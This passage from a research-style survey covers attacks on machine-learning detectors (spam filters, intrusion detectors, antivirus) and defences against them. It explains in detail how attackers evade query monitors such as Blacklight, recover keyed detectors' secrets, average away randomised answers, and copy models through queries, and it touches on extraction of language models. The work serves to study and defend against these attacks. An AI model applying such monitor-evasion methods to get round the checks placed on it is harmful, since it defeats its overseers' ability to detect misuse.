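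The surrogate attack succeeded less often than the anchor-point attack, but its samples were more varied. Against linear detectors, each successful sample was between 1.3 and 2.1 times as far from its five nearest neighbours as in the anchor-point attack. This makes a blacklist less useful against the surrogate attack. Its samples were more varied partly because the researchers let it make larger random changes.

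They also trained models on the three security datasets through Google's Cloud Prediction service, which did not disclose what kind of model it used. Both attacks had high success rates against these models too. On Spambase, every sample from the surrogate attack passed, although the surrogate classified only 48.1 per cent of the original emails correctly. As with the Qsar result, this may reflect how much the model accepted more than how well the attacker had learned it.

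Both attacks are indiscriminate, meaning the attacker is satisfied with any input that passes. A spammer has a particular advertisement to send, but these tests did not require successful samples to contain one. The percentages measure how easily an attacker can find and fill the region that a detector accepts. Getting a particular message into that region may be much harder.

### Ensembles that share the weight

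In their paper on dynamic defence, Sethi and colleagues built an ensemble of 50 linear models, each trained on a random half of the features, which decided by majority vote. They compared it with a single linear model on five datasets: artificial data, mouse movements of humans and bots, phishing web pages, and two pairs of handwritten digits. The anchor-point attack's success rates against the ensemble and the single model differed by about one percentage point on average. Between 93 and 99.6 per cent of the attack's samples got past the ensemble.

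To see why, suppose messages have nine yes/no features, and legitimate mail has all nine while spam has none. A filter that checks one feature and a filter that requires a majority of the nine each accept 256 of the 512 possible combinations, so someone who submits random combinations succeeds half the time against either. But a spammer who wants to change a message as little as possible has to change one feature to pass the first filter and five to pass the second. The ensemble makes that spammer's task harder, but this experiment did not test that effect.

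An ensemble might still help the owner notice an attack, because inputs that pass by a narrow majority look unusual. The researchers trained a similar ensemble on the original data and measured the share of attack samples that received between 25 and 75 per cent of its votes, which they call the adversarial margin density. A high value suggests that the owner could spot the attack without waiting for someone to label the samples. The density averaged 50 per cent among samples that passed the voting ensemble.

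The researchers then gave the attacker an ensemble too. After probing, the attacker trained 50 models on the detector's answers and discarded any anchor point on which fewer than 90 per cent of them agreed. This filtering ran on the attacker's own computer, so it needed no further queries. The success rate rose to at least 98 per cent on every dataset, while the contested share fell from 50 to 12 per cent on average. For the mouse movements it fell from 19 to 0.2 per cent, which would have left the owner with almost no sign of the attack.

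### Randomised answers

Sethi and colleagues next made the ensemble answer at random in proportion to its votes. If 40 of the 50 models vote to accept an input, the detector accepts it with probability 0.8. The answer hardly varies when the models agree, so the randomness mostly affects inputs on which they disagree. This reduces accuracy less than giving the wrong answer to a fixed share of all inputs.

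The randomness lowered the anchor-point attack's success rate by an average of 22.9 per cent when the attacker trusted every answer. An adaptive attacker submitted each exploratory input five times and kept it only if the detector accepted it every time. This raised the success rate by 16.7 per cent, to within about 5 per cent of the rate against the ensemble without randomness.

Repeating a query works because inputs on which the models disagree rarely get the same answer every time. An input that half the models accept has a 3 per cent chance of passing five times in a row. The chance is 33 per cent if 80 per cent of the models accept it, and 90 per cent if 98 per cent do. The inputs that remain are therefore mostly those that nearly all the models accept. Repetition takes up to 5,000 queries for 1,000 exploratory inputs, which matters if the owner monitors queries.

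Repetition can also reveal something that a fixed answer would have hidden. If an attacker submits an input *n* times and the detector accepts it with probability *p*, the share of acceptances estimates *p* with a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

In this design, *p* is the ensemble's vote share. When *p* = 0.8, an attacker can estimate it from 100 queries with a standard error of 4 percentage points, which gives the attacker an approximate score from a detector that returns only hard labels. A spammer can then tell whether a change to a message brought it closer to passing, even when the filter still rejects it most of the time.

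The owner could prevent the spammer from learning more by resending the same message if the random number were derived from the message and a secret value, so that identical messages always got identical answers. The spammer would then send slightly different versions with the same or nearly the same feature values and average the answers. To stop this, the owner would have to derive the random number from something that small edits do not change.

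Randomisation may work better against an attacker with a particular message to send. Sethi and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Vorobeychik and Li that choosing among classifiers with equal probability is the best strategy against targeted attacks, while not randomising is best against indiscriminate ones. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a spam filter switched at random between 100 ways of weighting its component models, and simulated attackers found it harder to evade. Their own test used an indiscriminate attacker, against which a fixed detector was already expected to do best. It shows that repeated queries can cancel out most of the noise, but it does not measure how much randomisation would hinder a spammer with a fixed text.

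### Leaving important features out

The same researchers argue that attackers learn too much from detectors that use all the available information. Suppose legitimate mail comes from an old domain and has a valid signature, while spam has neither. A filter that requires both accepts only one of the four combinations, so it is the hardest to get past by guessing. But a spammer who succeeds now has an old domain and a valid signature, and no rule based on these two features can separate the spam from legitimate mail. The provider then has to find a new feature and collect new data.

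A filter that accepts either property is easier to pass, since it accepts three of the four combinations. In two of those three, however, the spam lacks one property, so the provider can block it by requiring both.

Sethi and colleagues tested this with a strict detector that draws a tight boundary around legitimate examples and rejects everything else. On artificial data with ten features, the anchor-point attack got 4 per cent of its samples past the strict detector and 99 per cent past an ordinary one. With two features, the rates were 56 and 89 per cent, and on the mouse movements they were 88 and 99 per cent. None of the samples that passed the strict detector were contested. The researchers conclude that strictness can be a bad strategy in the long run. An owner might reasonably still choose it for a reduction from 99 to 4 per cent, but that result came from artificial data in which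 legitimate inputs formed a tight cluster, and the benefit was much smaller on real data.

Their alternative is to hide which features matter. The owner trains the detector on a random half of the features. The detector ignores the other half, so probing it cannot reveal that those features are informative. The owner keeps them for a second model, which can look for attacks or replace the first model after an attack.

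The researchers tested this against the attacker who filters anchor points with an ensemble. About 99 per cent of the attack samples passed whether or not the owner had left features out. The other results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Accuracy: all features | Accuracy: half | Contested samples: all features | Contested samples: half | Attack samples the second model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
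| Artificial | 100 | 100 | 1 | 17 | 67 |
| Mouse movements | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 65 |
| Phishing pages | 93.1 | 89.4 | 19 | 56 | 47 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 22 | 65 | 32 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5 | 94.9 | 16 | 52 | 32 |

The contested share rose from 12 to 39 per cent on average, so hiding the features restored most of the uncertainty that the filtering attacker had removed. The second model caught about half of the attacks that had got past the first. This helps an owner who expects some attacks to succeed and wants to recover quickly, but it doesn't protect the recipients of the first wave of spam.

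The error rate rose about tenfold on digits 1 and 7, from 0.5 to 5.1 per cent, and by half on the phishing pages. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as marginal because it was always below 5 percentage points, but a mail provider that handles millions of messages a day would notice either increase.

The contested share is also only an indirect measure of detection, because an alarm triggered by disagreement among the component models will sometimes flag legitimate inputs. The owner needs to know how often this happens. If the models disagreed on 1 per cent of a million legitimate messages, the alarm would flag 10,000 of them, which could easily outnumber the spam it caught.

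Using the second model also exposes its hidden features. Once the provider blocks mail that lacks a valid signature, the spammer can probe for that feature like any other. The defence therefore lets the owner recover from an attack once, or a few times if the owner divides the hidden features among several models. Sethi and colleagues left secure retraining to future work.

They argue that the approach does not violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know that every feature exists and is wrong only about which ones matter. The choice of hidden features resembles a key in that the owner can change it. Unlike a good cipher key, however, it gives no protection against an attacker who imitates legitimate mail in every respect, without trying to find out which features matter.

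### Hiding the slope

Gradient masking is meant to make a model's gradient useless to an attacker. It makes the output either so flat that the gradient almost vanishes or so irregular that the gradient points in unhelpful directions.

Suppose a linear spam filter computes a total *z*, flags a message if *z* is positive, and reports the score

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kz*)),

which runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for spam. The constant *k* determines how sharply the score rises near the threshold. For a message with *z* = 4, the slope of the score is about 0.018 when *k* is 1. When *k* is 10, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers would round the score to exactly 1 and might report a slope of zero, leaving the attacker with no direction to follow.

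The filter is no harder to evade than before, because it gives every message the same verdict with either value of *k*. The spammer still has to lower the total by 4, and deleting the same words will do it. A spammer who trains a surrogate on the verdicts also gets the same surrogate for both versions, and that surrogate has a usable slope of its own.

Gradient masking therefore offers little protection against the attackers in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, who saw only whether each input was accepted or rejected. These labels are constant except where the decision changes, so they provide no useful gradient, yet the attacks succeeded. The output of random forests, which are built from decision trees, also changes only in steps, but attacks computed on other kinds of model worked well against the forests Demontis and colleagues tested on handwritten digits.

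Masking can also mislead owners about their own detectors. A small gradient is a sign of robustness when the model's output changes slowly across the range of changes an attacker can make. In the example, the tiny gradient at *z* = 4 greatly underestimates the effect of deleting a few words, because the score is flat there but changes sharply near the threshold. An owner who relies on gradients should also check whether attacks built on a surrogate work better than attacks on the detector itself. If they do, the detector is probably less robust than its gradients suggest.

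In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. When a defence included a step with no usable gradient, they used a smooth approximation of that step to work out which way to change the image. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws, much as a black-box attacker averages repeated answers. Unlike the spammer in the example, they had white-box access, so they could adapt each attack to the defence's design.

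Designers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks, but they did not always test them well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen later defences whose designers had attempted such tests.

### Secret keys for intrusion detectors

A keyed detector follows Kerckhoffs's principle more directly, because its behaviour depends on a secret that the owner can replace. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied this idea to detectors that inspect the contents of network traffic. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something differs too much from it. Attackers can respond with mimicry, padding or rewriting an attack until it resembles normal traffic. Mrdovic and Perunicic built a detector without a key, then added a key to it, and presented a proof of concept in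 which the key prevented a mimicry attack.

Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010), in *KIDS*, developed this into a keyed intrusion detection system. The key is a set of characters that the system treats as separators between words. For example, if the separators are "/" and "?", the text "pay/home?id=7" splits into "pay", "home" and "id=7". If they are "a" and "=", it splits into "p", "y/home?id" and "7". The system uses the same secret separators to split its training data and the new traffic it scores. An attacker who assumes the wrong separators when padding an attack with common words may produce words that the system has never encountered.

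There are too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. Computers store such text in bytes, each of which can take 256 values. If any of these values may be a separator, the key could be any of 2²⁵⁶ sets of separators, or about 10⁷⁷.

Later work showed, however, that an attacker who could send inputs to KIDS and get feedback on them could recover the key extremely easily. The attacks needed only a small number of queries in each of two settings with different assumptions about the attacker. KIDS therefore did not provide the security its designers had claimed.

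Unlike a good cipher, KIDS lets an attacker test parts of the key separately. With a good cipher, an almost correct key gives results as useless as a completely wrong one, so an attacker cannot tell which parts are correct. In KIDS, whether a byte value is a separator affects how the system divides the text, regardless of the other separators. An attacker who can design an input whose score depends on one byte value can therefore test that value alone. Testing all 256 values this way takes 256 comparisons, perhaps a few hundred queries in all, instead of 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

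The preparation these comparisons need depends on the feedback the attacker gets. If the system reveals its anomaly score, a change in how it divides the text may be visible as a change in the score. If it reveals only whether it raised an alarm, the attacker must first use extra queries to find an input close to the threshold, where a small change in score flips the answer. The attacker can then reuse that input to test many byte values. An attacker who gets no feedback cannot make these comparisons, so an intrusion detector that silently sends alarms to its owner is better protected than a mail filter, whose answers any account holder can see.

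*Randomized anagram revisited* describes a similar failure in Anagram, a detector that models normal traffic by the short byte sequences it contains. One version of Anagram uses a secret random mask when it processes each packet. An attacker who could send chosen inputs for a short time was able to recover the mask, and could then evade the detector more easily than if it had not been randomised. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

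A detector that relies on a secret key can be easier to evade than an ordinary one if the key leaks. For instance, a filter that randomly ignores some words makes a spammer waste effort on changes that have no effect, but a spammer who learns which words it ignores can use them to write the advertisement. Owners should therefore measure how hard the key is to find, and also compare the keyed detector with the ordinary one assuming the key has leaked.

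### From secret separators to keyed learning

Keyed learning extends the idea from separators to the whole training process. The general procedure is public, but the owner starts with a secret key, such as one of 256 bits, and uses a standard cryptographic function to expand it into an unlimited sequence of bits that outsiders cannot predict. These bits determine the detector's features, training examples, learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings.

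This corrects one obvious weakness of KIDS. If an attacker discovers that the detector ignores a feature, they learn one bit of the expanded sequence, but the cryptographic function is supposed to prevent them from working out the original key or the other bits. However, they may not need the original key, because they learn more about the detector itself with each further discovery about its features or settings, and enough of these discoveries will let them imitate it.

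The 2019 framework for keyed learning distinguishes attackers who only observe traffic from those who can choose inputs and see the detector's answers. It also treats finding a useful input that the detector misclassifies as easier than working out the classifier or recovering the key. KIDS failed against an attacker who chose inputs to recover the key. To meet the standard set by that attack, a keyed detector has to withstand the same kind of attacker, even one who only wants to get something past it. The framework presents resistance to these attacks as a challenge for keyed learning, not a guarantee.

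A spammer who knows the public procedure could try to evade a keyed filter without learning anything about its key. They could collect similar mail, train 50 filters with 50 random keys, and look for a version of their message that passes at least 45 of them. If the provider had trained its filter the same way on the same data with another random key, the message would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of passing it too. The true chance would probably be lower, because a real provider's data will differ and the chosen message may have passed the spammer's filters partly by luck. But when most keys produce filters with similar weaknesses, a 256-bit key does not make a message 2²⁵⁶ times harder to disguise.

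More varied filters would make this attack harder, but the variety can reduce accuracy. A key that selects features without regard to their usefulness can leave out the best ones, and one that selects training examples leaves the detector with less data. An owner could keep only keys that produce accurate filters, but those filters are likely to rely on the same informative features and so share weaknesses again.

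Keys may be more useful when many organisations run the same product. If each has its own key, a message that a spammer has tuned by probing one filter is less likely to pass all the others. The owner can also change a key after an attack without designing a new detector. Both benefits depend on how often an evasion transfers between keys, which an owner can measure by training several keyed detectors, attacking one, and trying the successful evasions on the rest.

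### Defences without a suitable adaptive test

Voting ensembles, randomised votes, several forms of gradient masking, KIDS and randomised Anagram all performed much worse in tests against attackers who adapted to them than against attackers who did not. The adaptive tests of ensembles and randomised votes were indiscriminate, so they do not show how well these designs resist a spammer with a fixed message.

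Nobody tested the strict detector or the detector with hidden features against an attacker suited to its weaknesses. The attack that filtered anchor points with an ensemble was designed to defeat ensembles, and it gave the attacker no way to learn about features that the deployed detector ignored. Sethi and Kantardzic's attack starts from random combinations of feature values, so its samples need not have realistic values for those features. That helps explain why the second model caught about half of the samples.

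A spammer would probably start with real mail. Sethi and colleagues mention in *'Security Theater'* that an attacker could use legitimate emails from their own inbox. Such emails already have realistic values for every feature, including the hidden ones, and they start inside the strict detector's boundary. If the spammer changes them only slightly, the second model may accept the result as readily as the first. The difficulty would be fitting an advertisement into such a small change. The experiments did not measure that difficulty, which would decide whether hiding features works against this spammer.

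The single decision tree's resistance on Spambase is uncertain for a similar reason. Neither attack was designed for trees, and an attacker who suspected that a few features determined the classification could vary the features one at a time instead of all 57 at once.

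## Experiments on query costs and query monitoring

Combining models, randomising answers and adding secret keys all change a detector's answers. An owner can also control who gets answers and how many by limiting queries, looking for suspicious series of queries or closing accounts. These measures work only if they make queries expensive for the attacker, and the number of queries is a poor measure of that cost.

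### What a flagged query costs

A spammer can send harmless messages all day without attracting attention, but each message that the filter flags may bring a rate limit or a ban closer. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore charge for flagged queries separately:

cost = *Q* × *c* + *F* × *p*

where *Q* is the total number of queries, *c* is the small cost of sending one, *F* is the number that the detector flags, and *p* is the penalty for each flag. Only the detector's verdict matters here. A holiday photograph that the detector wrongly flags incurs the penalty, and a harmful input that passes does not.

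The polynomial bounds on evasion don't account for this difference, and neither did the designers of earlier attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of those attacks on a classifier of photographs, and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the picture its original label. At least half of the queries in every attack were flagged. The total number of queries could also be misleading when comparing attacks. The OPT attack made 9,731 queries, more than twice the Boundary attack's 4,555, but only 29 per cent more flagged queries.

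The researchers used two platforms' published rules to estimate the penalty for a flagged query. In 2023, Meta stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload 1,000 photographs to one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for repeated violations, which the researchers guess means five to ten. They conclude that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for an attacker as one that passes. This is an educated guess, since platforms disclose little about their filters.

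### Fewer flags, more queries

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to get fewer flags. Most of these attacks repeatedly locate the decision boundary between inputs that pass and inputs that the detector flags. This is like the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with each drop standing for a query and each broken egg for a flagged query. In a building with 10,000 floors, halving the range each time takes 14 drops and breaks about seven eggs. Going up one floor at a time breaks only one egg but may take 10,000 drops. Going up 100 floors at a time, and then one at a time within the last hundred, breaks two eggs and takes at most about 200 drops. The best method depends on how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than one that passes.

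The redesigned attacks made between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but the number of extra unflagged queries they needed varied enormously. It was low for RayS, an attack that is allowed to change every pixel slightly. On ImageNet, the paper's figures imply that the redesigned RayS made about 103 flagged and 287 unflagged queries, compared with 244 and 84 for the original. The total rose by less than a fifth, so the redesigned version is cheaper even if the penalty for a flagged query is only half the cost of sending a query.

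The version of HopSkipJump that limits the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered inputs was much harder to improve. Its flagged queries fell from 953 to about 610, but its unflagged queries rose from about 800 to 1.1 million. The modified attack is better only if one flagged query hurts the attacker more than roughly 3,300 unflagged ones. That figure falls inside the estimated range of 1,000 to 10,000, so it is unclear whether a real attacker would benefit. At 2,400 posts a day, one Twitter account would need more than a year to send 1.1 million queries. A limit on total queries would therefore obstruct this attack even though the detector would flag very few of them.

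The researchers also attacked a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach a given size of change, the original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The paper puts the increase in total queries at 21 per cent, but these counts give 38 per cent. If the owner restricted each account after seven flags, as Meta did, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. This penalty was hypothetical, because the company sells answers to anyone and does not punish customers for submitting sexual images. The changes to the pictures were also noticeable, though they did not disguise what the pictures showed.

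None of these tests used malware or email, which an attacker cannot adjust as finely as a photograph. The cost formula still applies to the earlier experiments on such data. Sethi and Kantardzic gave their attacker 1,000 probes without penalty. If the detector had flagged half the probes and the owner had closed each account after seven flags, the attacker would have needed 72 accounts. Training a surrogate on the detector's answers also draws flags, because the surrogate has to learn from flagged examples. An attacker who trains the surrogate on their own labelled data risks no flag until they send the finished message.

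### Monitoring a decision tree

Counting flags treats each query separately, but a monitor can also store past queries and look for patterns across them. Researchers had already used this idea in digital watermarking, where the owner hides a mark in an image and attackers repeatedly submit altered copies to a detector to learn how to remove the mark.

In *Forgotten Siblings*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2018) applied the idea to decision trees. A decision tree tests an input's features one after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. An existing attack copied trees by locating the boundaries of every leaf, which requires many queries close to those boundaries. The monitor therefore defines a margin along the boundaries and calculates the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it. It raises an alarm when this ratio, averaged over the leaves, exceeds 0.3. The average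 for simulated honest users never exceeded 0.2.

The researchers tested the monitor on five small public datasets. The last column of the table covers an attacker who knew about the monitor and sent many extra queries to look more like an ordinary user.

| Dataset | Average leaves in tree | Queries to copy the whole tree, no monitor | Queries before the monitor blocked the attack | Leaves copied by then (%) | Leaves copied by adapted attack (%) |
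|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9 | 100 |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20 | 46 |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10 | 8 |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20 | 48 |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11 | 11 |

The monitor did well on the larger trees, even against the adapted attack, which needed up to 86,354 queries. But its performance depended on the training data staying private. An attacker who had half of that data could imitate honest users well enough to copy all five trees completely. An attacker with a tenth of it copied between 29 and 76 per cent of the leaves. A spammer can easily collect mail that resembles a provider's training data, so the results for an informed attacker are probably closer to what a spam filter would face.

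The test also measured copying, which is harder than evasion. Eleven per cent of the wine tree is about ten leaves. If a malware detector had the same structure and one of those ten leaves was labelled "harmless", the attacker would know a complete set of conditions for getting past it, and blocking the attack after 978 queries might be too late.

### Monitors that look for similar queries

An attacker trying to evade a detector often adjusts one input step by step, sending many near-copies of it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a monitor that compares each query with the most similar ones from the same account and closes the account if they are too close. The paper combines this monitor with a separate defence against transfer, because an attacker can prepare an input on a surrogate model without sending the owner any near-copies.

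An attacker with several accounts can start each one with a clean history, so later monitors, such as Blacklight, pool the queries of all users. They also reject a query that resembles an earlier one instead of closing the account. Blacklight stopped every attack in its designers' tests.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, tested Blacklight and three other monitors against attackers who adapted. The monitors ran throughout, and the attackers did not know in advance which one was in place. Every refusal or ban reveals something about which queries the monitor flags as too similar, and the adapted attacks used that information.

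In their standard form, the six attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. For each of the four monitors and on every dataset, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time or more. Adapted attacks could also succeed without access to scores. On ImageNet, one that used only hard labels got past Blacklight 93 per cent of the time, with an average of about 1,000 queries per success. Some adapted attacks did much worse, including another hard-label attack that succeeded only 38 per cent of the time in the same test.

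One of the four monitors protected a detector of malware for industrial devices. Even before the attackers adapted, one standard attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Five of the six adapted attacks succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. These attacks changed the numbers that represent a program, which is easier than changing the program itself while keeping it working.

Feng and colleagues also tested Blacklight on a classifier of film reviews. It reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 100 per cent to zero, but an adapted attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time by changing an average of 20 per cent of the words. Changes on that scale might ruin a short advertisement. The researchers call these results preliminary.

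### The price of getting past a monitor

The monitors made attacks more expensive. One attack on small images needed about 900 queries without a monitor and 1,500 with Blacklight. Commercial services charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries would cost less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18. Against the 2019 monitor, which closes accounts, the six standard attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts each.

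Those dollar figures apply to a service that sells answers and does not penalize customers for what they submit. They understate the cost of attacking a mail provider that also punishes flagged messages, because Feng and colleagues priced all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues counted flags but did not model a monitor that compares queries. An attacker facing both measures would have to avoid flags and near-copies, but avoiding flags in the egg puzzle means taking many small steps, which produce near-copies. The two measures may therefore be stronger together than either study suggests, but neither study tested the combination.

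Making a monitor stricter also makes it refuse more legitimate queries. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold, the share of ordinary images that it wrongly refused rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a monitor can detect at a given rate of false alarms. The problem may be worse for email than for photographs, because legitimate newsletters, receipts and calendar invitations are often nearly identical.

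A monitor could answer suspicious queries at random instead of refusing them, so that the attacker learns less about its rules. In Quiring and colleagues' experiment, this worked as well as blocking, and the attacker made a million queries without copying any more of the tree. It would be a strange choice for a spam filter, because some of the random answers would put spam in the inbox.

Short attacks also give monitors few queries to analyse. Feng and colleagues tested a standard attack that changes random squares of a picture. Against one of the image monitors in their tests, it succeeded 29 per cent of the time on small pictures, and successful attempts took an average of three queries.

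### A theoretical limit on watching queries

These experiments leave open whether a better monitor could recognise every attempt to copy a model. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) partly answers this question. It covers defences that try to detect model extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A model's owner wants such a defence to be both complete, meaning that honest clients can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches attackers and prevents them from reverse engineering the model.

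Karchmer proves that no efficient defence of this kind can have both properties for every model that a polynomial-size decision tree can express, even if completeness takes only a basic form. The proof assumes that a cryptographic problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits. The solver receives many random strings, each labelled by whether the chosen positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and must find the positions even though some labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible when the strings are long. Karchmer needs a strong version of this assumption, under which even algorithms that take somewhat less than exponential time fail.

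*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies how someone can learn a function through queries while an observer who reads all the queries and answers gains no information about what the learner is trying to learn. If no efficient test can distinguish an attacker's queries from an honest client's, the monitor has to block both or neither. The attacker does not need to know how the monitor works or react to its answers.

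This result is about guarantees, so it does not imply that every monitor fails in practice. It covers decision trees, and Karchmer's extension to a wider range of query distributions works only for models that depend on very few features. It also concerns copying a model, not getting one message past it. It does not apply to an owner who is willing to restrict honest clients, for example by limiting everyone to 50 queries a day, however innocent their queries look.

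Karchmer also describes when a complete and sound defence would be enough. If no one can learn the model efficiently from ordinary examples alone, then forcing every client to query like an ordinary one would protect it. This would give an owner a reason to choose a complex model, provided its complexity makes learning provably hard, which having many layers does not guarantee.

### Text generators in 2025 and 2026

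Many defences against model extraction assume that attackers' queries look different from ordinary inputs. That assumption fails when the attacker has genuine samples, and by 2025 some designers had stopped relying on it.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten defences and six extraction attacks in a single benchmark. The benchmark covers language models that generate text, not detectors. In each attack, the attacker sends questions to a large model and uses its answers to help train a smaller one. Three of the defences monitor queries. The researchers calibrated these on batches of ordinary queries, then tested whether they could tell new ordinary batches from batches sent by an attacker.

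In the benchmark, each defence's effectiveness varied with the attack, so a good result against one attack is weak evidence that a defence works in general. Four of the six attacks took their questions from a shared pool of public chat logs and test questions, so little in an individual question need look suspicious. The benchmark also includes two adaptive attacks, but both rewrite the model's answers after receiving them and leave the queries unchanged, so they do not test the monitors against an attacker who adapts to them.

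The results would be hard to apply to a spam filter. One answer from a language model can contain hundreds of words for the attacker to train on, while a hard label from a detector is a single bit. The attackers in the benchmark were also trying to reproduce a model's abilities, not to get a harmful message past it.

### Secrecy and control over access

In a survey of model stealing, Oliynyk and colleagues (2023) point out that allowing only black-box access is not enough to protect a model. Secrecy hides the model's workings, while access control limits who can query it, how often and with what consequences. An owner can have either without the other. A mail provider that published its filter's weights could still limit queries to its own servers, but spammers would run the filter on their own computers. A company that sells a detector as a program can hide the model inside it, but a buyer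 can then test files without limit on a disconnected computer.

Rate limits, bans and records of past queries are useless against that buyer, because the owner never receives the queries. Quiring and colleagues therefore propose monitoring only for models outside the attacker's control. With a private copy, the penalty for a flag in the cost formula is zero and a query takes only computing time, so an attack that needs a million queries may become practical.

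*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models to users while the owner keeps control over their use, states the limit formally. If an attacker holds the model and can get unlimited authorised answers from it, no scheme can protect it perfectly, because the answers alone eventually suffice to reconstruct what it does. To prevent copying, the owner has to limit the number of answers. For an attacker who receives answers to random inputs, the paper gives a limit proportional to

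( *d* + log(1/*δ*) ) / *ε*²

where *d* measures the model's complexity, *ε* is the error rate that makes a copy good enough to worry about, and *δ* is the probability that sets how reliably the limit must hold. Doubling *d* nearly doubles the number of answers that the owner can safely give when *d* is large. If only a copy with half the error rate would be useful to the attacker, the owner can give four times as many.

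Complexity therefore clearly helps against copying when the owner can enforce a limit on the number of answers. If the attacker has a private copy, complexity only means they have to run it for longer.

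## Laboratory copies of malware detectors made without knowing their features

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker knew which features the detector used. Keeping the features secret hinders copying less than an owner might expect, because the attacker submits whole files and the detector's own software works out the features. The attacker can train a surrogate on different features of the same files, as long as those features also separate harmful files from harmless ones.

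### Programs as pictures

In *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, Ali and Eshete (2020) assumed an attacker who knew that the detector accepted Windows programs and returned a hard label, but did not know its features, model type or training data. The detector was a smaller version of MalConv, a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes as input, and it classified 93 per cent of programs correctly.

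The attacker turned each program into a picture. In one version, the colour of each pixel showed the value of a byte. In the other, it showed how random the bytes in that part of the file were. The attacker then took Inception V3, a network already trained to classify photographs, and retrained only its last layer on 16,000 programs labelled by the detector. For comparison, the researchers trained a surrogate with the detector's own features and architecture.

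The surrogate that matched the detector's design agreed with it on 80.1 per cent of 11,810 other programs. The surrogate using byte-value pictures agreed on 82.2 per cent and the one using randomness pictures on 88.7 per cent, so mismatched features did not reduce agreement. The matching surrogate probably did worst because it had to learn everything from 16,000 programs, while the other two used Inception V3, which was already pretrained.

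These figures are less impressive than they look, because 83 per cent of the comparison programs were malware. If the detector was right about 93 per cent of the programs, it flagged between 76 and 90 per cent of them as malware, and a surrogate that flagged every program would have agreed with it that often. The mix may also have favoured the randomness pictures, which matched the detector better on malware, while the byte-value pictures matched it better on harmless programs.

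A second test used EMBER, a public dataset of features from a million programs, and the detector that comes with it. The detector was built with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Half of the comparison set was malware, so flagging everything would have scored only about 50 per cent. A LightGBM surrogate agreed with the detector 97.1 per cent of the time, and three other kinds of model agreed between 86.3 and 89.9 per cent of the time. Using a different kind of model therefore reduced agreement in this test. But every surrogate had the detector's own features, because EMBER contained no programs to turn into pictures. The attacker also used 150,000 labelled examples.

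The accuracies in the paper are hard to reconcile with the 97.1 per cent agreement. If a detector is right on 97.3 per cent of a set of files and a surrogate is right on 88 per cent of the same set, they can agree on at most 90.7 per cent of it. The figures must come from different files or different labels.

Ali and Eshete did not test evasion. High agreement between the surrogate and the detector does not establish their claim that attacks which succeed on the surrogate would succeed on the detector "by transitivity". An attacker looks for inputs that the surrogate gets wrong, and the two models may differ on those inputs.

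### Copying antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, built surrogates of three research models and four commercial antivirus products, then used the surrogates to disguise malware. The research models were the EMBER detector, plus a decision-tree model and a neural network that were both trained on Sorel20m, a dataset of 20 million programs. The attacker knew the features of all three research models and could make 25,000 queries to each.

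The attacker did not know the features of the products, which the researchers called AV1 to AV4. The products also combined machine learning with other methods, such as signatures of known malware and hand-written rules. The researchers limited the attacker to 4,000 queries per product. All seven targets returned only hard labels.

The attacker mostly chose queries by training a surrogate, submitting the programs it was least certain about, and retraining it on the answers. Every surrogate used EMBER's features, whatever the product used. There were four kinds:

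- a plain neural network
- an ensemble of decision trees
- a network that also received each program's true label, so that it could learn when the target was wrong
- a network that also trained on a separate public dataset, which contained only features and so could not be used to query the products

The table gives the highest percentage agreement with the target that each kind of surrogate reached when set to flag at most 1 per cent of harmless programs. The last column gives the target's own accuracy, which is also how often a surrogate that always gave the true answer would agree with the target.

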